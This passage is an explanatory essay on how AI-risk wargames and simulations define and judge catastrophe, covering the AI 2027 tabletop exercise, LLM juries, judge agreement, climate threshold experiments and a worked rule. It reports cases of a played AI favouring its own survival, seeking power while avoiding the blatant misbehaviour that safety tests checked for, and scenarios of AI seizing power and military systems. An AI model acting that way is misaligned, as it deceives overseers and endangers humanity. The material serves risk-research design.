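The AI Futures Project runs an exercise based on *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid AI progress. Steven Adler, who played the AI in one session, describes a dozen participants, including one who played the US president and another who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months of game time, and the AI became more capable every round.

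Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity. In this exercise, whether the AI takes over depends on what its player tries, how the other players respond and what the facilitator allows, not on the dice.

This gives players more chances to prevent a catastrophe than a single safety roll at the end, but it also makes the result depend on one person's ability. Adler notes that his plans were probably worse than those of a real superintelligence, so a session in which the AI fails to take over may be too reassuring. If the facilitator instead makes the AI more persuasive than a real system would be, the AI may take over too easily.

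Two sessions with different starting assumptions had opposite results. In one, the US government was unusually worried about AI and unusually competent. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. China's counterproposal failed to attract even economic partners such as Brazil because they were afraid to oppose the US.

In the other session, China was the worried and competent government. It had less computing power and influence than the US, and little to offer a US government that didn't want a deal. The AIs won easily. Safety tests at US companies had mainly looked for blatant misbehaviour, which the AIs avoided while seeking power.

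The difference in bargaining power is a plausible explanation for these results, but two sessions are weak evidence for it. The AI's goals are drawn at random and can be friendly or hostile. If half of all draws produced a hostile AI that always won whatever governments did, and the other half produced a friendly one that never took over, there would still be a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that humans won the first session and AIs won the second. One participant also thought that China could have played more aggressively. To compare the two policies, the organisers would need to repeat each several times, ideally with the same AI goals under both policies.

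The verdict "the AIs won" is also incomplete. The AI in that session had some ethical constraints, and one of its goals was to follow published principles that included human rights. People might therefore have lived well after the takeover, as in Growiec and Prettner's cornucopia scenario, so the facilitator should record how people are living as well as who is in control.

Facilitators in large games have to make many such decisions quickly. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a forum post, describes The Endgame, in which a game master resolves the actions of about 40 people over three rounds. A commenter who had also taken part in an AI Futures exercise wished that both games could respond more accurately to creative strategies instead of depending on quick, improvised rulings. The Endgame took an hour and a half and the AI Futures exercise more than six hours, so a longer game doesn't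 necessarily solve the problem.

### Writing the crisis in advance

RAND largely avoids such rulings in its AGI exercises by deciding beforehand how the crisis will develop. In its Robot Insurgency scenario, players act as senior US national security officials. They first learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who carried it out. In the second and last turn, a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have spread through computer systems worldwide.

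The players recommend a response in each turn, but the second briefing doesn't depend on their first recommendation. All four groups therefore faced essentially the same crisis, which makes their discussions easier to compare. RAND used those discussions to identify what the government would need in a real crisis, such as a faster way to work out who was behind an attack.

The design can't show which response would have worked. If a researcher counts the spread of uncontrolled agents as a catastrophe, the failure rate is 100% whatever the players do. If the researcher requires more than 50 deaths, the 26 in Los Angeles aren't enough, and the result depends on how many people died in the similar attacks that the briefing reports elsewhere.

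Players in a scripted exercise may still have to decide whether the situation counts as a crisis. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran, one of the six issues that dominated discussion was when AI-enabled cyberattacks become a national crisis instead of a routine problem. A facilitator could ask each official to write down the point at which they would declare a crisis. The answers would show how much disagreement there is among people who might have to make the real decision.

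### Language models as players and judges

In a 2026 simulation of the race to AGI, language models act as both players and judges. Four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek) compete for computing power, capital and influence, and each company's own model plays it. Each turn represents a year. Three juries rule on what happens, and each consists of a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model:

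- The Jury of Alignment reads each company's reasoning and proposed actions before they take effect. If they break the rules, the company gets up to two chances to revise them before it loses its turn.
- The Grand Jury scores the state of the world for "universal prosperity" from 0 to 100. It also scores how well each company behaved that year.
- The MacroJury updates the values that guide the US and Chinese governments, such as their tolerance for risk. It takes the median of its members' answers, and no value can move by more than five points a year.

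The closest thing to a catastrophe rule is the "dominant win", which occurs if one company's final score is at least twice the runner-up's. According to the designers, a dominant win could indicate either exceptionally good behaviour or a dangerous concentration of power, so a designer who wanted to count catastrophes would need another test to tell them apart. The rule would also miss a world that two equally powerful companies controlled together.

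No dominant win occurred in dozens of trial runs. That is weak evidence that power would stay balanced, because each run lasted only three years.

A ratio also depends on how generous the judges are. Suppose two companies receive 60 and 29 points. The leader has more than twice the runner-up's score, so this is a dominant win. If more lenient judges give each company ten extra points, the scores are 70 and 39 and the win is no longer dominant, even though the companies are in the same order and still 31 points apart.

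The designers found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when used as judges, struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce limits on resources and values, and gave less justification for their rulings. Newer models handled the arithmetic. An ordinary program could also do these calculations, as the simulation's code already does for limits on computing power, leaving the jury to rule only on questions that require judgement.

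Contrary Research runs a game for human teams with a single language model as game master. In each of six rounds, five teams submit up to three actions, and the model decides what happens and updates each team's private scores. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so chance may affect the result without anyone seeing it, although the organisers say the game has no dice and no luck.

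The game's introduction mentions catastrophe as a possible result but doesn't define it. The team with the highest combined score at the end wins, so there would still be a winner if the model described a nuclear war in the last round.

Simulated nuclear crises raise a similar problem. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) puts frontier models in these crises to observe how they make decisions, since much of the earlier work on this could only be theoretical. Payne's simulations also helped inspire the four-company simulation's design.

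A crisis simulation needs to separate its escalation scale from its rule for when a run is lost. The scale ranks actions, perhaps from a diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war, and the rule sets the threshold on that scale for a loss. If the threshold is the first use of a nuclear weapon, a warning shot over the ocean followed by a ceasefire counts the same as the destruction of a hundred cities. If it is all-out war, a strike that kills two million people may not count as a loss. A designer can avoid choosing between these thresholds by recording both the highest level of escalation and the number of deaths in each run.

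### How human and machine rulings compare

Language models often rank results similarly but score them differently. *GAUGE* (2026) tested four models as judges of AI agents that carry out tasks for users. The judges ranked the agents similarly, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. But GPT-5.5 gave scores about 0.8 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 did on a seven-point scale. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found the same pattern with three judges, of which Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest.

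When a catastrophe rule uses a cut-off, two judges can rank runs in the same order and still disagree about which ones are catastrophes. Suppose a run counts as a catastrophe if the judge scores human control below 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a second judge scores every run 0.8 points lower than the first. A run that the first judge scores 3.5 passes with that judge but fails with the second. If the first judge's scores are spread evenly across the scale, switching judges changes the verdict in about 13% of runs. A researcher who compares two policies should at least use the same judge for both.

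Models are also worse at ranking results that are close together, as the results of two AI policies may well be. In *GAUGE*, the judges' rankings of the top eleven agents correlated only weakly with the agents' measured success (between 0.25 and 0.51), and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the agreement between its judges to their being able to check each prediction against what the real environment had done. Nobody can give a judge the real outcome of an AI takeover, so language models may agree less about whether humans have permanently lost control.

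Humans also disagree with one another. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed among themselves. But the evaluators in that test were judging the quality of chatbot answers, a much more familiar subject than the end of human influence.

A researcher can test a model's consistency by giving it the same record a hundred times and counting how often its verdict changes. This is an advantage over a human judge, who would remember the earlier ruling. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong if the model misinterprets the record in the same way every time.

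Facilitators and language models can both be biased. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they push their game's story in particular directions because they both designed and facilitate it. They also recruit new facilitators through their professional networks, which limits the range of views. Language models can favour agents built on related models. In *GAUGE*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored all agents more generously than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap between the two judges' scores was about 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others.

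This could affect the four-company simulation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a related model on every jury, while DeepSeek has none. Claude improved on its starting position more than any other player, which could reflect better play, favourable judging or both. Taking the median limits the effect of one biased judge, but it doesn't help if all three have the same bias.

Language models can make rulings in much less time than facilitators. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost 200 hours, an average of more than four and a half hours each, and usually involved eight to twelve players. A language model can read the records of thousands of simulated games in that time.

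Human facilitators' biggest advantage is probably in handling outcomes that nobody foresaw. They can ask a player what a move is meant to achieve, and they may notice that an official who approves every decision has no real power to refuse. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that plain model judges rely on patterns in language without checking the facts, which can lead to false evaluations in specialised fields. Such a judge might accept the statement that "humans retain final approval" because it sounds reassuring.

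Some judges can use tools to look for evidence, such as by running a program or searching for a document. A different paper with the same title, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), compared five such judges and found uneven gains. In a game, a judge could use a tool to check whether the officials had ever rejected an AI system's advice, if somebody had recorded this.

Human facilitators also miss things. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it harder to keep track of the state of the world in online games, where players talked in many private chats at once. A model could quickly read all of those messages and point out possible signs of catastrophe, and a human could then decide what they meant and make the final ruling.

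### Written criteria, separate panels and measured agreement

Written criteria are the simplest way to make rulings more consistent. For the safety roll in Intelligence Rising, a designer could start with a 30% chance of safety and add ten percentage points for each safety technology the players had developed, up to 90%. These numbers are arbitrary, but every facilitator would use the same odds in the same situation. Facilitators could still depart from the formula if something unexpected happened, as long as they recorded the reason.

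Judges also need clear questions. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* recommends asking a model for a yes-or-no answer or a comparison between two results, because these answers tend to be more stable than scores. "Can any human institution still replace the AI systems that run the power supply?" is therefore a better question than "How much control do humans have, from 1 to 7?" The paper also recommends presenting results in random order, checking the judge against human ratings, and using a judge other than the model being evaluated.

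The final ruling should come from people who didn't design the game. Wargamers use the term "white cell" for participants whose only job is to rule on moves. A designer could give the white cell the full record of a game, including secret actions, without telling its members which policy the researchers were testing. Each member should write down a verdict before the group talks, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the others.

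Discussion may not help a panel of language models much. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) recreated the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a single juror gradually persuades the other eleven. The dissenting agent kept to its role, but the others seldom changed their minds, and the most common result was a hung jury. Only one of the models tested, Llama 4 Scout, produced a verdict. A catastrophe rule that required a unanimous panel could therefore leave most runs without a result. A yes-or-no majority vote among an odd number of judges always produces a result, though a narrow majority deserves less confidence than a unanimous vote.

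Researchers can also measure how well judges agree. *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026) tested an AI system that answers questions about simulations. Two experts rated the system's answers without seeing each other's ratings or those of the model judges. The study then compared each model judge's ratings with the experts' average, measuring the size of its errors, how closely its ratings correlated with the experts', and whether it was harsher overall. Checking for harshness could reveal a judge that ranks runs correctly but declares too many catastrophes.

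For rare events, the percentage of runs on which judges agree can be misleading. Suppose two judges each find 10 catastrophes in 100 runs, but only 5 of these are the same runs. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 runs that neither counted, so their agreement is 90%. But if each judge had picked 10 runs at random, they would still agree on about 82% of runs. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

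*κ* = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judges in this example agree more than expected by chance, but they agree on only 5 of the 15 runs that at least one of them called a catastrophe.

Checking whether judges agree takes little time compared with running the games. If two new judges each spent 20 minutes on each of 43 endings, the work would take about 29 hours in total. The designer could then look at the runs they disagreed on, rewrite the unclear criteria and ask other judges to apply the new version.

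Some disagreement may remain because people have different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe. In the example, the designer could report that both judges found a catastrophe in 5% of runs and at least one did in 15%. If the runs are meant to compare policies, the researcher should also compare them using each judge's verdicts separately, to see whether the same policy does better under both.

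## How the rule changes what players do

The rule for deciding when a catastrophe has occurred can also change how people play. Players who know the exact threshold can plan around it, and players who lose everything in a catastrophe may take fewer risks than players who lose nothing. The designer therefore has to decide what players lose in a catastrophe and whether to tell them where the threshold is. Evidence on these effects comes from laboratory games about climate change, played for real money.

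### Paying to prevent a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a group would reach a joint target when everyone suffers if it falls short. The rules are described in a later study that reused the design, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left, and the fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it falls short, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version.

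A player who contributes an equal share of the target, €20, has €20 left. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. Reaching the target is therefore financially worthwhile only when the risk is above 50%.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. The players evidently responded to the size of the risk. But even at 90%, half of the groups failed, although the players knew exactly how much they needed to raise and failure left each of them an average of €16 worse off than an equal split would have.

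### A known threshold and an uncertain one

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how players behave when they don't know how much they must contribute to avoid a loss. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

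When the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In another version, the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss, whether or not they knew how large it would be. Four of them had bought enough chips to have some chance of avoiding it, but that chance was never more than 20%.

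Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the players are about to reach it by buying 15 chips each. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €1, but the group ends up with 149 chips and everybody, including her, loses €15. Nobody gains by cutting back, so the players only need to coordinate.

Suppose the group has 150 chips and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. One more chip raises the chance of avoiding the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Including the €0.05 payment, she gets back €0.20 of the €1 she spends. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would do best to buy all 200, but each player would rather others bought them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone.

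The students' promises changed too. When the threshold was uncertain but the loss was known, the average group pledged about 158 chips and bought 77. When both were known, 98% of students bought at least as many as they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg's questionnaire suggests that students facing an uncertain threshold used large proposals to encourage others to contribute.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the width of the range. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 payment, and it reduces her expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range. Buying the last chips is therefore worthwhile only if the range is no wider than

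15 / 0.95 = 15.8 chips

The results changed sharply around that width:

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same games, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

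The formula also implies that players should tolerate a wider range when the loss is larger. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, they should tolerate a range of about 32 chips, which would include the fourth row. If the loss were as large as extinction, they should tolerate almost any range. But Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test larger losses, so the formula may not hold for an AI catastrophe. Buying nothing also remains an equilibrium however large the loss is, because no player can save the group alone.

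### Repeated play and a late warning

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, each player chose a contribution only once. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment with ten rounds, so players could react to what others had paid. The 240 participants played in groups of six, and each received $40. If a group's total payments fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, but before round six, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower.

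| What the group knew | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The wider warning had no significant effect. The narrower one significantly increased contributions, but the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance because each version had only ten groups. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrower warning paid at least $132 ($22 a person), the amount needed to be completely safe.

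Uncertainty did less damage here than in the one-shot game, and some of the damage came from the high price of safety rather than poor cooperation. The threshold could be as high as $240, and players would have had to give up all their money to be sure of meeting it. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group facing that range does best by paying about $107, which gives it a 44% chance of avoiding the loss. The actual groups came close to this. A high failure rate in an AI exercise could likewise mean that the players cooperated badly or that the designer made safety too hard to achieve, so it helps to calculate the best result they could have achieved.

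Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none, so hiding the threshold from players has a different effect from leaving it out of the game.

### Language models respond less to the risk

Huynh and colleagues had five language models play Milinski's game 3,950 times, with risks from 0 to 100%. Four of the models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, even though this could only lower their own score and helped nobody.

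The prompt affected this behaviour. In the original version, the loss was a "disaster" and the group "must" reach the target. Replacing such words with neutral ones made little difference at zero risk. Adding that only the model's own payoff mattered reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's average contribution at zero risk from 19.9 units to 1.4. Even with this addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed clearly more at high risk than at low risk, with 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. Several models could correctly identify which choice had the higher average payoff, yet contributed the same amount whichever it was.

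A designer who tests a new penalty on language models might therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that people wouldn't respond either. These results cover only five models in one game, but they are a good reason to run the game with the risk set to zero first. If the players still pay to prevent a catastrophe that can't happen, the penalty isn't motivating them.

The experiment also shows that an exact target gives a group little protection against one player who contributes too little. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, usually by contributing two units each in every round. When one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced a Gemini player, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, one person also caused each of the two groups that failed with a threshold of exactly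 150 chips to miss it. Groups of models that contributed more than necessary could make up for Qwen's shortfall.

### What carries over to AI exercises

If a facilitator announces that AI becomes uncontrollable at exactly level 8, the players have an obvious reason to stop at level 7. Real governments would argue about whether the danger starts at level 5, at level 12 or not at all. The climate experiments suggest that announcing the line would make the players more cooperative than the people they represent. That difference is a serious problem if the exercise is meant to predict whether an agreement would hold, but a smaller one if it is meant to teach officials how an agreement works.

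A known threshold also encourages players to stop right next to it. When the threshold was 150 chips, the average group bought 151. If players in the invented game know that they lose when AI makes more than 50% of key decisions, they may settle at 49% and treat this as safe. The designer can't tell from such a run whether the players would have been more careful if they hadn't known the threshold.

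Keeping the threshold secret doesn't fully reproduce the real uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg's students knew the range and knew that every value in it was equally likely, but nobody has a comparable range for AI. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) comes closer with a game for language models whose prompt mentions a hidden threshold but gives no range. However, crossing that threshold brings a reward, so the game doesn't show how agents would behave near a catastrophe. A tabletop exercise whose facilitator decides what counts as a catastrophe also has a hidden threshold, even if the designer never thought of it as one.

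People may also disagree about the threshold instead of being equally unsure. In the game of Intelligence Rising with the Singapore Agreement, Alphabet's player reasoned that if anyone was going to build AGI, it should be Alphabet, because it had done the most safety research. A player who believes the threshold is further away for their own team has less reason to stop when the others do.

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) adds that misinformation can create uncertainty about a threshold, and models players who can pay for information about it. An AI exercise could copy this by letting teams spend part of their budget on safety tests that narrow the range of possible thresholds. Hurlstone and colleagues' results suggest that narrowing the range only slightly might not change anybody's behaviour.

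The biggest difference from the climate games is that a single actor may be able to cross an AI threshold. In the climate games, the group's total determines the result, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. If the most reckless developer determines the risk, as in Polborn's model, nobody else's caution can compensate. If six developers each independently have a 95% chance of holding back, all six hold back only about 74% of the time. Success rates from the climate experiments may therefore not carry over to an AI model, even when the threshold is known.

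### When one side can win and everyone can lose

In the same game of Intelligence Rising, one of the US government players backed Alphabet's attempt to build AGI, knowing that it might destroy everyone. The US had just failed to join the Chinese-led coalition, and helping Alphabet seemed better than letting China win.

Afterwards, the player was disturbed by how easily they had given up on cooperation for a slim chance of victory, and compared the decision to Russian roulette. They partly blamed the set-up, which allowed one team to win or everyone to lose but didn't allow a shared victory, and they wanted a version that did. They wrote that their earlier efforts to cooperate came from their own preferences, not from any incentive in the game.

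This is one person's recollection, but an invented two-player game shows why the complaint is reasonable. A and B each choose whether to hold back or gamble on AGI, which has a 60% chance of being safe. If the AGI is safe, its owner gets 10 points and the other player gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both players lose *L* points. If both hold back, they share a cooperative victory and get 4 points each. If both gamble, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system goes into use.

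If A gambles alone, A's expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4*L*, or 6 − 0.4*L*. The table gives A's expected score for three penalties:

| Penalty *L* | A gambles, B holds back | Both hold back | Both gamble | A holds back, B gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 20 | −2 | 4 | −5 | −8 |

With no penalty, A should gamble whatever B does. If B holds back, A does equally well either way at a penalty of 5, and better by holding back at any higher penalty. Above 5, the prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes a coordination game, as it does in the climate experiments when the threshold is known. Without the cooperative victory, both players would score zero if they held back, and the penalty would have to exceed 15 to have this effect. Giving players something to win together can therefore reduce the penalty needed.

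No penalty in the table stops A from gambling once A expects B to gamble. Gambling then improves A's score by 3 points at every penalty, because the risk of catastrophe is 40% either way. Tan's race between two countries has the same feature. A's incentive would change if each player's system went into use and needed its own safety roll, as in Intelligence Rising. If both players gambled, the chance that both systems were safe would be 36%, so A's gamble would raise the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 64%. If the players split the 10 points when both systems were safe, a penalty above 7.5 would make A hold back even if B gambled.

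The penalty can also be too large. At 1,000 points, even a 1% chance of catastrophe lowers a player's expected score by 10 points, as much as a complete victory adds, so players should let almost anybody win to avoid a small risk. The US player saw that they could value humanity's survival so highly that it no longer mattered who won, but felt that playing this way would spoil a competitive game. If the purpose is to learn how governments might behave, the penalty should reflect how much the players' real counterparts would fear a catastrophe, which may be less than the designer thinks they should.

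### Shared losses, individual scores and no scores

Taking the same number of points from every team after a catastrophe does not deter players who care only about finishing first. If two teams have 30 and 20 points and each loses 20, they finish with 10 and 0, and the same team wins. The same would be true in a game like Contrary Research's, where the highest combined score wins. Declaring that nobody wins does deter the leader, but a team that is already behind still has nothing to lose by gambling. A catastrophe deters that team only if it is worse than coming last, perhaps because the players lose real money or points that count towards a later game.

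Huynh and colleagues' results also illustrate the danger of rewarding players for beating the others in their group. In Milinski's game, the player who contributes least in a group earns the most on average, whether or not the group reaches the target, unless missing it brings certain loss. Huynh and colleagues simulated a single group of six in which models tended to copy higher earners. At a 90% risk of loss, groups of the models that this process favoured reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30, the process instead favoured a model that contributed its fair share.

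Players can also bear losses individually, as in some of the formal race models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but increased their own risk of a setback. It concludes that people's attitudes to risk don't fully explain the unsafe choices, and that fear of falling behind also contributed. The experiment didn't test whether people would be more careful if their choices could also ruin their rival.

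Leaving out scores avoids these problems but makes the result depend more on who is playing. The US player wasn't sure whether to act as a real administration would or as an altruist in government would, and switched between the two. Another player in the same role might have gambled earlier or not at all. This freedom suits exercises focused on negotiation. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* describes one, the World Climate role-play, in which delegations receive briefing memos but can decide freely on emissions, forests and climate funding.

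In an unscored AI exercise, the facilitator could still ask each player, before the first turn, to rank four endings from their role's point of view: victory for their own side, victory for a rival, shared control, and catastrophe. If a player ranks a rival's victory below catastrophe and later risks catastrophe, the choice reflects what they think their government wants. If they rank catastrophe last and risk it anyway, the facilitator can ask how likely they thought it was.

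## Writing a catastrophe rule and testing it

Suppose a researcher uses a small computer model to compare AI policies. The model runs for ten one-year turns and treats the world as a single society that starts with 8.2 billion people. A program applies the catastrophe rule at the end of every turn. The model, its results and most of the cut-offs below are invented.

### The rule

1. Purpose: the rule is for comparing policies by how often AI causes a disaster within ten years. It is not for estimating how likely such a disaster is in the real world.
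2. State variables: at the end of each turn, the program records deaths, and the supply of food, electricity and medicine per surviving person as a percentage of its starting level. It also records who could control the armed forces, the power supply and the courts. One of these systems is "lost" if AI runs it and no human institution could take it over within a year. An institution counts only if people outside it can remove its leaders.
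3. Mass death: AI causes at least 10 million deaths in any five consecutive turns.
4. Collapse: at least two of the three supplies have failed. A supply fails when it drops below 50% and recovers when it is back above 60%.
5. Loss of control: at least two of the three systems are lost.
6. Attribution test: for mass death and collapse, the program reruns the same turns with the same random draws but without the AI action that started the harm. Only deaths and failures that disappear in the rerun count.
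7. Hold period: collapse and loss of control must last for three consecutive turns. The program then continues the run for ten more years, 100 times, while the government tries every recovery measure on a list published with the rule. The condition counts if it ends in fewer than five of these continuations. Otherwise, the program repeats the check after each turn in which the condition persists.
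8. Results: a run is a *catastrophe* if it meets clause 3, 4 or 5, subject to clauses 6 and 7. It is *undetermined* if, at the end of turn ten, a collapse or loss of control is under way but hasn't met clause 7, or if an AI-caused disaster is still killing people and has killed at least 5 million in the last five turns. Any other run is *no catastrophe*. Play continues to turn ten in every case.
9. Unforeseen cases: a panel of three people who did not build the model reads the record without knowing which policy was in force. Each member writes down one of the three results before they talk, and the majority decides. If all three differ, the run is undetermined. The ruling applies to every run with the same feature.

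### Reasons for the clauses

The purpose clause matters because a rule that suits one use can be wrong for another. For example, a rule meant to warn governments would have to trigger much earlier. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), which guides officials who assess proposed laws, notes that one model can give different sensitivity results in different assessments because the data and assumptions change. A researcher who reuses this model for another question should test the rule again.

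The state variables include a condition about removing leaders to cover dictatorships. Without it, a run in which one family commands an AI army would count as human control.

The figure of 10 million deaths comes from Bostrom and Ćirković's definition of a global catastrophe, and the five-year window comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Mass death needs no hold period because it can't be reversed.

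There is less precedent for the collapse clause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes no numerical threshold for collapse, but it says an assessment would need a list of the functions that matter, a measure of their loss, and a standard for sufficient restoration. Here, the functions are the three supplies and the standard for restoration is 60%. Setting the recovery level above the failure level prevents a supply that fluctuates between 49% and 51% from restarting the count every year. The supplies are measured per surviving person because total food production could halve after a pandemic that killed half the population, even if every survivor ate as well as before.

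If the rule for loss of control required only one system to be lost, it would record a catastrophe in a society that had automated only its power supply. A rule requiring the loss of all three would not record one while AI ran the army and the courts but people still ran the power supply.

The attribution test applies the necessity test by removing the AI's actions and rerunning the game or model. It also excludes ordinary deaths, since those occur in the rerun too. A war that people fight over AI with their own weapons won't count, because there is no AI action to remove. The researcher can list such wars separately for readers who think they should count.

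A hold period cannot show that a loss is permanent, so the program also runs the 100 continuations. If the true chance of recovery were 10%, there would be only about a 2% chance that fewer than five continuations recovered. The results should still describe the loss only as "no recovery in ten more years by any listed measure".

If the rule allows an undetermined result, the program doesn't have to classify every run as a catastrophe or not. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are catastrophes and 40 are undetermined. The failure rate is between 5% and 9%. If a rival policy's range is 6% to 7%, the researcher can't rank the two policies without playing the 40 undetermined runs for longer. The European Commission warns against the false confidence that comes from "quantification at all costs", and reporting the failure rate as simply 5% would be an example.

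The panel includes outsiders because designers may have a stake in the result. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that designers who also rule on a wargame's moves could steer it towards a conclusion that suits a sponsor. The panel might have to rule on a run in which AI companions become so appealing that people stop having children. None of the clauses covers this run, because nobody has died early, supplies are plentiful and humans could take back control of every system. Each ruling applies to all similar runs, so a researcher can't limit its effect by referring only those that make a favoured policy look bad.

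A tabletop exercise could use most of this rule, but without reruns, the panel would have to judge whether the harm would have happened without AI and whether the players could still recover.

### Three test runs

Before using the rule, the researcher should try it on a few runs whose events are easy to understand. In the first, terrorists release a virus that they could not have made without an AI model's help. In the second, people gradually hand over control and nobody dies. In the third, AI agents seize the power supply and the armed forces, but humans take them back.

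| Turn | Virus | Handover | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No harm | No system lost | No system lost |
| 2 | No harm | No system lost | No system lost |
| 3 | 35 million die | Courts lost | No system lost |
| 4 | 25 million die; electricity falls to 45% and medicine to 40% | Courts still lost | No system lost |
| 5 | 2 million die; electricity recovers to 62% and medicine to 65% | Armed forces lost too | No system lost |
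| 6 | No further deaths | Both still lost | Power supply and armed forces lost; 4 million die in blackouts |
| 7 | Supplies above 80% | Both still lost; 3 of 100 continuations recover | Humans retake both |
| 8 | Supplies above 90% | Power supply lost too | No system lost |
| 9 | Supplies back to normal | All three lost | No system lost |
| 10 | Supplies back to normal | All three lost; incomes up 60% | No system lost |
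| **Full rule** | Catastrophe in turn 3 | Catastrophe from turn 5 | No catastrophe |
| **Deaths-only rule** | Catastrophe in turn 3 | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

The virus meets the mass-death clause in its first year. It also causes a collapse in turn four, but supplies recover a year later, so the collapse doesn't count. The final record shows a catastrophe followed by a full recovery. A reader who cares only about permanent losses can leave this run out.

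In the handover, the second system is lost in turn five, but the program can't confirm the catastrophe until turn seven. The record should give both turns. The delay does no harm in a computer model, but in a live game, the players would play two turns without knowing that they might already have lost.

A deaths-only rule with the same threshold of 10 million deaths gives the same result for the virus and the seizure but does not count the handover as a catastrophe. If one of the policies paid for human officers and judges to keep their skills, the rule would give it no credit for preventing runs like the handover.

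The seizure is a near miss. It killed 4 million people, but humans lost two of the three systems for only a year. The rule scores this run the same as ten peaceful years, even if humans won by luck. Over many runs, the failure rate still includes the danger, because the same seizure will succeed in some of them. If humans fail to retake the systems half the time, about half of the seizures that start early enough will meet the loss-of-control clause. A researcher with only a few runs can't rely on this and should report near misses separately.

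A seizure that began in turn nine and still held at the end of turn ten would be undetermined.

### How much the death threshold matters

Death tolls from wars and disasters often roughly follow a power law, in which the share of events that kill more than *x* people is proportional to

*x*<sup>−*a*</sup>

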